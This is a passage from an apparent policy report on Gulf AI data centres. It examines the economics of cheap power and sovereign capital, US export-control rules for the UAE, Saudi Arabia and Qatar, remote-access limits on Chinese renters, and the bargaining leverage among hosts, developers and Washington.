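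On these figures, Saudi power saves a 1 GW cluster between $140 million and $250 million a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of the annual cost of an American site. At Abu Dhabi's industrial price and the higher PUE, the power would cost about $135 million more than in the United States. Saudi oil revenue was about $200 billion in 2024. Even at Humain's 2034 target of 6 GW, the saving on power would be less than 1 per cent of that, and the state would get it only if tenants paid as much as they would in America.

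A host could still earn a rent by charging more than its costs. Suppose Humain made a profit of 20 per cent on top of an annual cost of $8.5 billion per gigawatt, which already includes a return on capital. It would earn $1.7 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $10 billion at 6 GW. That would be an excellent business, but it would equal only 5 per cent of Saudi oil revenue and could not replace oil. The same margin would matter more in the UAE, where a 5 GW campus would earn $8.5 billion a year. Before the Iran war, the International Monetary Fund expected the country's budget surpluses to average about $32 billion a year. The UAE estimate assumes that Emirati companies own everything on the campus, but American partners will own part of it.

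Speed is a better reason than cheap power to expect such margins. A developer facing a wait of years for a grid connection in America might pay well over cost for a site that can open sooner. Alexander argues that the Gulf states can take large energy projects from conception to operation within a few years, much faster than the United States. But data centres there run late too. Epoch AI notes that one in the emirate of Ajman, similar to the first Stargate UAE buildings, is more than a year behind schedule. Any premium for speed would also shrink as more American sites opened.

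Patel and colleagues emphasise cheap capital instead, arguing that it gives Gulf investors a huge advantage and should make their data centres very inexpensive. For a $37.9 billion cluster, Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, cutting the financing cost by one percentage point would save $379 million in the first year, more than the Saudi power saving. But if a sovereign wealth fund accepts a 5 per cent return when it could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere at similar risk, the apparent competitive advantage is a subsidy from past oil income.

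### Who pays for the cheap power

Electricity prices in Saudi Arabia are partly a political decision. In March 2021 the cabinet approved a rate of 18 halalas, or 4.8 cents, for licensed cloud companies, after Google and Alibaba decided to bring their cloud services to the kingdom. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reduces power tariff to boost cloud computing* (2021) called the rate one of the cheapest in the world.

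The fuel behind that price could often earn more abroad. Alexander writes that Gulf governments have traditionally sold gas to power producers at well below market prices. Saudi Arabia makes just over a third of its electricity from crude and fuel oil, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia's unbeatable AI pitch*. A barrel of crude burned in an ordinary steam plant produces roughly 550 kilowatt-hours, which would sell for about $26 at the cloud tariff. The barrel would sell for much more on the world market, and the $26 also has to pay for the power station and the grid.

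Solar power weakens this objection. A Saudi solar project won a contract in October 2025 at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so even a 4.8-cent tariff might leave a profit. But a cluster also needs power at night, and the batteries to supply it add to the cost. In the same month, Masdar, an Abu Dhabi energy company, began building a plant that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with a very large battery. The plant was originally meant to make hydrogen and ammonia for export but will now mainly supply data centres, so using clean electricity for computing can also mean giving up export income.

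Marks describes the Saudi government as "paying itself" to absorb the cost of cheap energy. The Public Investment Fund finances Humain's data centres, the National Infrastructure Fund has committed $1.2 billion in financing to AI infrastructure, and the energy ministry is building the power supply. The state hopes this support will attract private money. Marks thinks the government can cover the gap between the tariff and the real cost of power when data centres use 1 per cent of the country's electricity, but that the gap may become a fiscal problem at 11 per cent. Utilities, other industries or households might then have to pay more, or the data centres might lose their cheap rate.

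The 11 per cent figure comes from the high-growth scenario in the study by Alshehri and colleagues. Saudi data centres used 2.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, less than 1 per cent of the total. By 2030 they could use between 10.2 and 42.2 terawatt-hours, and the study treats the low end as a credible basis for planning. Each cent per kilowatt-hour that the tariff falls below the full cost would require an annual subsidy of $28 million at 2024 usage and $422 million at the high end for 2030. At that high end, a gap of 5 cents would cost about $2 billion a year, around 1 per cent of Saudi oil revenue. The government could afford that as long as oil sold well, but the subsidy would cancel much of any profit the data centres made.

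Marks also credits KAPSARC with an estimate that cheap power cuts the lifetime cost of a Saudi data centre by 30 per cent. But the KAPSARC study took that number from a trade publication, and its own model suggests a much smaller effect. There, doubling the electricity price from 4.8 to 9.6 cents raises the cost of computing by roughly 10 per cent at a site with a PUE of 1.7. How heavily the data centre is used has a far larger effect. Each unit of computing costs about seven times as much at 10 per cent of capacity as at nearly 80 per cent.

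Marks's doubts about demand therefore matter more than the doubts about power. Most American training is already committed elsewhere, so Gulf sites would depend on inference and would have to compete for it with established data centres in Virginia, Dublin and Singapore. Customers in the region are dependable but may be too few to fill Humain's planned capacity. Alshehri and colleagues also warn of overcapacity and recommend adding sites only as realistic demand forecasts justify them.

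Abu Dhabi seems to want to avoid an open-ended subsidy. MENA TECH's *Abu Dhabi plans dedicated power tariff for AI data centers* describes a price that would reflect the cost of supplying large computing sites, so that households and small businesses don't pay for them. Warner's *Tested by war, Abu Dhabi charts its energy and water future* (2026) reports that the emirate has set aside almost $82 billion over ten years to expand its grid and make it greener, though that covers all electricity users. Its energy company TAQA is also building a 1 GW power plant for data centres, at a cost of 3.6 billion dirhams (about $1 billion). Banks are lending around 85 per cent of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025). If tenants pay the full cost of power, oil income will subsidise them less, but Abu Dhabi's price advantage will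 also shrink.

### If oil keeps paying

The clusters currently look more like a way to spend oil income than a replacement for it. Zalayat writes that Gulf governments are paying for the move into AI with income from high oil and gas prices. A government that builds clusters with oil money doesn't need taxpayers' consent or quick profits, so rentier theory can still apply to the clusters, if it is right about the Gulf at all.

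The supporters' argument that hosts will follow the rules to protect their business is less reassuring if the host doesn't mainly want profit. A government that values a cluster for prestige, military protection or the industries it might attract can run it at a loss for years, so losing customers is less of a threat. It may still worry about losing chips or American support.

The state of the oil market would then affect how carefully a host runs its sites. A long slump could leave buildings half empty and strain budgets for security and monitoring. Marks writes that Chinese AI companies would be the most natural customers for spare Gulf capacity because they are short of computing. An operator that needed money would therefore be more tempted to accept customers whom Washington wants to exclude. High oil prices carry a different risk, because they let a government keep building without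 finding tenants. Alexander notes that the Iran war could even improve some Gulf budgets if it keeps oil expensive.

Subsidised clusters also change who benefits from oil. In Luciani's allocation state, the government distributes oil money at home, whereas cheap power for a data centre may mostly benefit a foreign AI company. Citizens may not notice unless the subsidies grow large enough to raise household electricity prices.

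*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the idea of an AI rent much more broadly. It argues that once AI can do most jobs, any government could live on taxes from AI companies and would have little financial reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. The best objection comes from research on oil states by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea made very slow progress. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they feel threatened by revolt, even if they don't need people's work. Drago and Laine discuss this research and reply that advanced AI would help a state detect and suppress threats, so the pressure to share would fade. The objection shows that rent doesn't always lead to neglect, but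 it is less reassuring about accountability, because Oman's rulers provided welfare without giving up power. The income that Drago and Laine have in mind would also go mainly to the companies that own the models and the governments that tax them, so a Gulf state hosting the computing would receive only part of it.

### What would settle the question

Much of the missing evidence is in contracts. The fees that OpenAI and other tenants pay, the share of capacity they use and the price of their electricity would show whether a cluster earns more than its full costs. Audited accounts from Humain would also help, especially if they separated foreign customers from Saudi government bodies and identified tenants with Gulf shareholders. The Emirati investor MGX, for example, holds a stake in OpenAI, so some of what OpenAI pays to use Stargate UAE could be Emirati money returning to the country.

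The clearest test will come when the first chips need replacing, probably in the early 2030s. If tenants' fees have paid for the new chips and still left a large surplus, hosting is earning something like a rent. If the Public Investment Fund or Mubadala has to put in more money, oil is still paying for the computing. To count as a rent, the surplus should remain after deducting the cluster's fuel at export prices and its capital at the return the fund could have earned elsewhere. It should also persist once American developers can easily get power at home, since a profit that disappears then would have come from a temporary shortage.

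## What US export rules require of Gulf clusters

A Gulf fund willing to keep paying for new chips also needs American permission to receive them. BIS grants or withholds that permission under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover shipments of advanced chips from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends largely on the destination's country group. Group A:5 consists of close partners such as Britain, Germany and Japan. The D groups cover countries that raise concerns about national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3) or missile technology (D:4), and countries under American arms embargoes (D:5). A country can belong to several groups. D:5 has more than twenty members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions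 on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### From the 2023 licence to the November 2025 approvals

BIS began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. From 17 November 2023, sellers needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in D:4. Since that date, sellers have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the office receiving the chips is in Dubai. BIS restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

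Under a licence requirement, officials can approve a sale and attach conditions, so companies had a reason to offer safeguards. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and responsible use. The agreement applied only to that partnership, and its full text is not public.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace this bargaining with a general system. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different tiers of countries. It created an authorisation for data centres abroad and a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Three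 days earlier, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

However, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months. During that time, BIS enforced it only for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. For the Gulf, this restored the position of late 2023.

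The US–UAE framework that followed in the same month set out the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, and the UAE promised to match its AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. The Emirati government has since reaffirmed that promise, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The framework did not change the law either, so companies still had to apply for a licence to send chips to the campus.

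In November 2025, the Commerce Department granted the first large approvals for Gulf companies, allowing G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or the equivalent. Stratfor's *U.S. Approves Sale of Advanced AI Chips to Saudi, Emirati Tech Companies* (2025) calls them servers, but 35,000 full racks would draw several gigawatts, so the figure almost certainly refers to chips. If each chip is equivalent to two or three H100s, each approval covers 70,000 to 105,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of what Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. With the same chips, Humain would need more than twenty approvals of this size to reach its 2030 target of 1.9 GW.

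Both approvals came with security and reporting requirements, but the Commerce Department did not publish the terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the companies must report, whether American officials may enter the buildings, or what would count as a breach.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5. Chips sent to the UAE still require a licence unless the final recipient and every end user are on a list of exempt recipients. Had BIS not kept this requirement for the UAE, the change of group would have ended it, because BIS was not enforcing it for A:5 countries.

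US export rules give Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, a chip exemption with no end date or quantity limit. The exemption does not cover state-owned corporations or contractors working for an agency. The agencies also qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets them receive many military and dual-use goods without individual licences.

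That distinction may be hard to apply in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also chairs G42 and MGX. A ministry could lawfully import many chips and then want G42 to run them. On a plain reading, G42 would need its own approval, but American officials would have to learn who was operating the machines.

Eight American companies are also on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Their approval covers their subsidiaries and, like the government agencies' approval, does not expire. They can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, for example to import thermal cameras to guard a data centre. Neither Anthropic nor any cloud company from a third country is on the list.

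G42 and Core42, its cloud business, are the only Emirati companies on the list. Their exemption covers chips but not Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS left the column for their addresses blank, explaining that an approved company may receive items at any of its addresses in the UAE. The approval therefore doesn't tie chips to an inspected building. Khazna, which is developing Stargate UAE, is not named. BIS expressly extends the American approvals to subsidiaries but names only one subsidiary in G42's entry, so Khazna might need separate approval if it owned the chips.

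The exemption for G42 and Core42 will expire on 6 April 2027. According to the explanation of the rule in the Federal Register notice, the companies can keep their status by becoming "U.S. companies" by that date or applying for fresh approval. BIS does not define "U.S. companies". The term could refer to the location of the headquarters, the place of incorporation or the nationality of the owners, and a sale of shares to American investors might satisfy one definition but not another. But the legal text has no exception for a company that becomes American. The exemption expires automatically unless BIS issues a further notice, so officials will have to act even if G42 completes a sale in time.

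BIS has announced that it "intends to favorably review" applications to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE that involve MGX. This policy does not exempt MGX from needing a licence, so officials can still attach conditions.

Any other company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it to the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to notify the applicant. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences, have no stated role. For Strategic Trade Authorization, BIS says it will consider an applicant's compliance record and ability to follow the rules, but it gives no separate criteria for chips.

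The list also doesn't set a maximum number of chips or a security standard for the buildings, or require reports on who uses the computing. G42 may have made private commitments on all of these, and the conditions of the 2025 licence presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under it. But an exporter who sends G42 another 100,000 chips today doesn't need a licence, so officials can't use one to impose such terms. This supports Just Security's argument that Washington gave up a means of control.

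The list has one important limit, which is that approval does not override part 744 of the regulations, which restricts exports based on how an item will be used and who will use it. G42 can receive chips freely and still break the law by serving certain customers. But a large gap in part 744 made this limit much less useful until November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company could not buy advanced Nvidia chips for a data centre in the Gulf without a licence, but it could rent them, since using a server in Riyadh from Shanghai moves no chip across a border. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore lawfully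 serve customers in countries to which nobody could have shipped the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed the gap on 19 November. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is based in those places. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions.

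The rule also covers a change of use. A Gulf operator might buy chips for local customers and two years later rent a large block of them to a Chinese developer. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the operator, the owner or someone else, would then need a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. The rule also applies to indirect access, so at Neom, for example, Humain would have to consider Nebius's customers as well as Nebius itself.

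Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future exports. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban rentals to Chinese companies outright. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users. Systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify, according to TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers*.

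Enforcement depends heavily on the operators, which have to check whether people in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers. A state-owned operator will do this properly only if its government wants it to, so the rule's warning to host countries matters in the Gulf. BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower position in the export-control system. The UAE could lose its new A:5 status if it tolerates evasion by its companies' customers.

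The new rule also removed the worldwide licence requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, restored the older requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For Saudi Arabia and Qatar, this mostly brought the text into line with what BIS was already enforcing. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries covered because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. BIS describes the new licences as an addition to current requirements, so the July terms for the UAE should still apply.

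The same rule abolished ECCN 4E091, the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so no existing licences disappeared, but American export law no longer has a category specifically for advanced model weights. A developer doesn't need a licence under 4E091 to copy its best model to a cluster in Abu Dhabi, although the chips that run it are still closely controlled.

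Some of these requirements may change, because they come from an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold for "significant" computing and on how chips are added up. The firm also calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable.

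### How much computing the threshold allows

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for the power of a chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed in trillions by the bit length gives roughly 15,800 either way. BIS counts "dense" speed, which excludes the gain from skipping zeros that can double the figure in a chip's advertising.

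| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 333 |

TechPowerUp rounds these results to 750 and 330. Both numbers are small compared with the planned Gulf sites. The first phase of Stargate UAE should have about 253,000 H100-equivalents, so an operator would cross the threshold by renting 0.3 per cent of it to Chinese companies. At that site's ratio of computing to power, the rented share would draw about 0.6 MW.

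A customer could still do useful work below the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A cluster of 760 H100s would provide that many hours in about five months. But Colossus 2 has roughly 2,000 times the computing power of a cluster at the limit, so a single rental below the limit would not support a frontier training run today.

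The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked data centers" that share resources and work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps exceed it in total by renting just under 12 million TPP at each of several unconnected sites. Splitting the work this way would seriously hamper training, because the chips in a large run have to exchange results constantly. It would matter much less for inference, since different sites can serve different users.

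The type of chip matters as well as the number. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing case by case sales to customers in China of chips below 21,000 TPP that also meet a limit on memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200. The B200 is well above the TPP limit. Renting in the Gulf is therefore most valuable to a Chinese developer when it gives access to newer chips that the developer has little prospect of buying.

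### How the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compare

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country group | A:5, but chips still need a licence unless the recipient is on the list | D:4 | D:4 |
| Chips for government agencies | No licence needed, including for the armed forces | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chips for state-linked AI companies | G42 and Core42: no licence needed until 6 April 2027. MGX: licence needed, with favourable review | Humain: licence needed; the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Qai: licence needed; no approval on the public record |
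| Chips for American companies | No licence needed for eight companies and their subsidiaries | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Abu Dhabi without a licence but needs one to send them to Riyadh. The rules are in one respect stricter for Saudi Arabia than for Malaysia, which BIS has singled out as a diversion risk. American companies can still send chips to their operations in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter meets the reporting requirements. BIS offers that exemption only for the five countries it added in November, so it doesn't apply in Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

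American officials therefore have the least control over new chip shipments to the UAE, the Gulf state with the largest project. They can approve or refuse each sale to Saudi Arabia or Qatar and write conditions into the licence. In the UAE, they have already approved the main buyers, so their remaining controls are the restrictions on customers, the threat of removing a company from the list, and the deadline for G42. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive goods.

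None of these differences reflects how accountable a government is to its own people. BIS did not cite greater disclosure to Emirati citizens among its reasons for upgrading the UAE. The list does make public which companies may receive chips freely, but that disclosure also comes from a foreign regulator rather than the host government.

### No safety test for the models

These rules cover where chips go and who owns or uses them. They do not require any safety check on the models a cluster trains. If G42 trained a frontier model on its own chips in Abu Dhabi, it would not have to notify BIS of the training run, test the model for dangerous abilities or show that it could stop the run.

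BIS justifies the November rule partly by the risk that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or support cyberattacks, but it deals with that risk by restricting companies from particular countries. An Emirati, French or American customer could train the same model on the same machines without this licence. The exemption for recommender systems depends on the kind of AI involved, but it covers the whole category without requiring anyone to test a model.

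Part 744 also contains older restrictions on helping to make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These would apply if an exporter knew that a customer wanted chips for such a purpose. They would not cover a general-purpose model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens without anyone intending it. The July rule also lifted some of the missile-related restrictions for the UAE.

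The abandoned control on model weights would have given American officials a say in where a developer could send an advanced model, but a licence to export the weights would not have been a finding that the model was safe to run. The procedure for adding companies to the UAE list also includes no role for anyone who tests AI models.

Licences could still carry safety conditions. BIS could require Humain, Qai or MGX to report large training runs and let an outside evaluator examine the resulting models. Published descriptions of the November 2025 approvals mention security and reporting but no safety conditions like these, though the full terms might contain more. BIS could require the same of G42 if the company seeks fresh approval before April 2027. OpenAI, Oracle and the other American companies on the UAE list have no renewal date, so imposing safety conditions on their chips there would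 probably require a new rule.

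## Who can pressure whom once a cluster is running

American officials can ask for concessions before the chips ship. Afterwards, the machines stand on land the host controls and draw power from its grid. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors tend to lose bargaining power once their assets are in place. His theory, known as the obsolescing bargain, fitted mines and oil fields, which last for decades. It may fit a computing cluster badly, because AI chips become outdated within years and, for now, only American suppliers can replace them in large numbers.

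### Vernon's theory and the oil companies

*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how bargaining power shifts from a foreign company to the host government. Before investing, the company gets good terms because it can still go to another country and has money and skills that the host lacks. Once it has built wells and pipelines that it cannot move, the government can use them as leverage, and local firms learn enough to replace the company. The original terms also start to look unfair if the investment proves much more profitable than expected. The government raises taxes, adds conditions and may eventually take the assets.

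Oil followed this pattern in the early 1970s, when a wave of nationalisations gave producing governments nearly all of the profits.

Some companies protected themselves even then. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda, an American rival with no allies in Chile, got nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated the National Energy Program by getting the US government to help, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment.

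The theory was much less accurate outside natural resources. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they arrived, when they wanted access to its market, and lost some of that power as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on the carmakers. High-technology companies kept their bargaining power especially well because the host country still needed their next product. Eden and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that a company's bargain must worsen over time and treat the relationship as a series of negotiations that either side may win.

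Vivoda (2008), in a thesis on the oil industry, notes that host governments and foreign companies usually clash over how to divide the benefits and over extraterritoriality, the reach of one country's laws into another. Both disputes have already arisen over Gulf computing. American officials have asked for investment in exchange for chips, and they want to see who uses machines in the UAE.

### Why a cluster is unlike an oil field

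Seizing chips becomes less attractive with time. Suppose an American company installs $10 billion of chips in a Gulf data centre and they lose value evenly over five years. A host that seized them after one year would get chips worth $8 billion, but after four years they would be worth $2 billion. The host would also lose its supplier. An oil field, by contrast, often becomes more tempting to seize as drilling shows how much oil it holds, and a government that seizes one can pump from it for decades.

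Vernon also assumed that the foreign investor's money was at risk. At Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the buildings and probably owns the chips, while OpenAI is a tenant. The Emirati side has therefore sunk billions into a site that needs American replacement parts, software and customers, so Washington and OpenAI could gain bargaining power as construction advances. Vernon's argument applies better where an American cloud company owns the machines and rents the building.

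Withholding new chips puts pressure on a cluster's owner only slowly. If shipments stopped, the cluster would still run the same models just as fast, but it would fall behind other clusters. The record for a single site doubles about every seven months, so a record-holding cluster that stopped growing would have an eighth of the record after 21 months. That would matter much more to a government that wants to train frontier models than to one that wants to run a chatbot for its ministries.

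Cutting off the supply of chips also works better as a threat than as a punishment, because once Washington has refused all further chips, the host has less to lose by breaking the remaining rules.

The threat would weaken if the Gulf could buy elsewhere. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, written by four American policy scholars after a visit in late 2024, reports that Emirati officials repeatedly said they broke with China on AI mainly because of America's technological lead. Microsoft officials told the group that moving onto American cloud systems could "lock" the country in because switching would be expensive. CSIS is sceptical, since companies with enough good engineers, such as Anthropic, already work across several providers. G42 also wants its customers to be able to ignore which chips they are using. But Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*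 (2025) reports that the other suppliers G42 was considering were AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. These companies would give G42 some protection in a dispute with Nvidia, but they are all American, so it would still be exposed in a dispute with Washington.

### What each party can withhold

The timings below are rough estimates, because nobody has yet used most of these levers against a large Gulf cluster.

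| Who holds it | Lever | How fast it affects a running cluster | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | New chips | Slowly, over one to several years | Lost American sales; a stronger reason for the host to try Chinese suppliers |
| US government | Approvals for G42 and other buyers | A rule can change in a day, but installed chips keep running | A dispute with a military partner; delays for American tenants |
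| US government | Software updates, repairs and technical support | Weeks to months, as faults and security holes build up | Harm to American companies on the same machines; less trust in American technology elsewhere |
| US government | Military protection | A threat works at once; a withdrawal takes months | A weaker position against Iran; danger to American staff and data centres |
| Host | Electricity | Minutes | Lost fees; a warning to every other tenant |
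| Host | Physical possession, including entry to the building | Hours | Probably the end of American chip supplies |
| Host | Land and permits | Slow; mainly blocks expansion | Idle investments by its own state companies |
| Host | Bases and diplomatic help | A threat works at once | Some of its own protection |
| Developer | Its models | Minutes to hours | Lost customers; possible penalties under the contract |
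| Developer | Its staff | Days to weeks | Loss of direct control over its equipment |
| Developer | Moving work elsewhere | Days if it has spare capacity, otherwise months or years | Rent on unused space; scarce chips at another site |

The host state's fastest options can stop a cluster but cannot make it do anything useful. Cutting the electricity, for example, would end the service that the state is paying for or profiting from. US chip controls work too slowly to stop a training run already under way, though they may shape what a Gulf company does over several years.

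The United States and the Gulf states depend on each other militarily. American forces use bases in the Gulf, and Gulf rulers want American help against Iran. Withdrawing either would affect interests far larger than a data centre, so a threat to do so over, say, customer records would be hard to believe.

Who can apply which kinds of pressure also varies by country. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ considerably in how much operational control Americans keep. Where Humain's own staff run the machines, an American developer would have less effect by withdrawing its engineers than OpenAI would by doing the same at Stargate UAE.

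The host can also withhold information with little effort. According to the Reuters report *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*, the Emirati ambassador in Washington stopped staff of the House committee on China from meeting G42 and Emirati officials in July 2024. A committee spokesperson replied that Congress would get more involved in the negotiations over Microsoft's investment. Later that year, the United States nevertheless reportedly approved Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.

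### How much developers depend on their hosts

A developer's freedom to leave depends on having access to enough computing capacity elsewhere. Just Security reported in July 2026 that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March, after Iranian strikes. Amazon could absorb the loss because it has data centres in many other countries. A developer that had put a third of its computing on one Gulf campus could not move that much work quickly, especially when chips are scarce everywhere.

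Microsoft is more exposed to pressure from the UAE than most companies. According to CSIS, G42 and Khazna were building three data centres for it there in late 2024, with a combined 160 MW and room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 H100s. Microsoft's board seat and stake in G42 may protect it, as Kennecott's alliances did in Chile, but they also give it more to lose in a dispute.

The war has strengthened the bargaining position of developers that have not yet committed to a site in the Gulf. Just Security's analysts assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. A developer negotiating now can use that comparison to ask for lower prices or stronger rights over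 the site, but one whose models already run there has less bargaining power.

### G42's break with China

The United States got its clearest concessions before it had supplied many chips. In November 2023, the New York Times reported on G42's links to Chinese companies, and within weeks G42 announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers, according to Fortune (2024). *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) notes that the Biden administration had already flagged the company as a security risk. Middle East Eye cites a Financial Times report that US intelligence learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles.

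G42 told the CSIS group that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though a company representative admitted that much of it had already depreciated heavily. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) reports that US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped broker Microsoft's investment the following April. Under the deal, G42 reportedly may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and it needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armed forces.

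The pressure worked best on things Americans could see, such as the removal of Huawei servers. It was harder to tell whether Abu Dhabi had given up its interests in Chinese technology. G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, another investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. The state telecoms company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024 that covered its data centres. Emirati officials never promised to break with China altogether, and one strategist told CSIS that the idea was "anathema".

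The episode also showed how leverage can weaken, since a country that has made one concession has less reason to make another if it can't tell what it will get in return. One Emirati official told the group that the government was hesitant to go further until Washington explained what would earn the UAE a better place in the export rules. Another complained that the UAE was "grouped with our crazy neighbors" in the same category as Yemen and Pakistan. A G42 executive said that the cost of complying with American requirements was driving away customers.

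### Chips in exchange for investment

In 2025 Washington used the same leverage mainly to get money. It had once planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, but raised this to as many as 500,000 in the May 2025 deal. No chips were shipped under the deal for almost five months. According to *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, BIS issued the first licences, worth several billion dollars, only after the UAE made concrete plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. None of those chips were for G42.

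The matching was to be dollar for dollar, and the timing of later licences would depend partly on progress with Emirati investments. This gave Washington repeated chances to apply pressure, much as a stream of new products had protected high-technology manufacturers in other countries. In November, Washington approved 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of the 100,000 a year the company had sought.

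Some American officials told Bloomberg that the United States had not got enough in return for the larger quota, particularly on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. Officials also disagreed about Huawei's rival offer to the UAE, which consisted of a few thousand older chips and remote access to better systems in China. David Sacks saw the offer as a reason to hurry, while other officials saw its small size as proof that Huawei could not compete.

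The small offer supports the view of the officials who wanted to ask for more. If a few thousand old chips were the UAE's best alternative, it could hardly have rejected a deal over stricter security terms. But the delay hurt Washington too. Emirati officials grew frustrated, and Huawei had already been telling them that slow approvals proved the United States was an unreliable partner.

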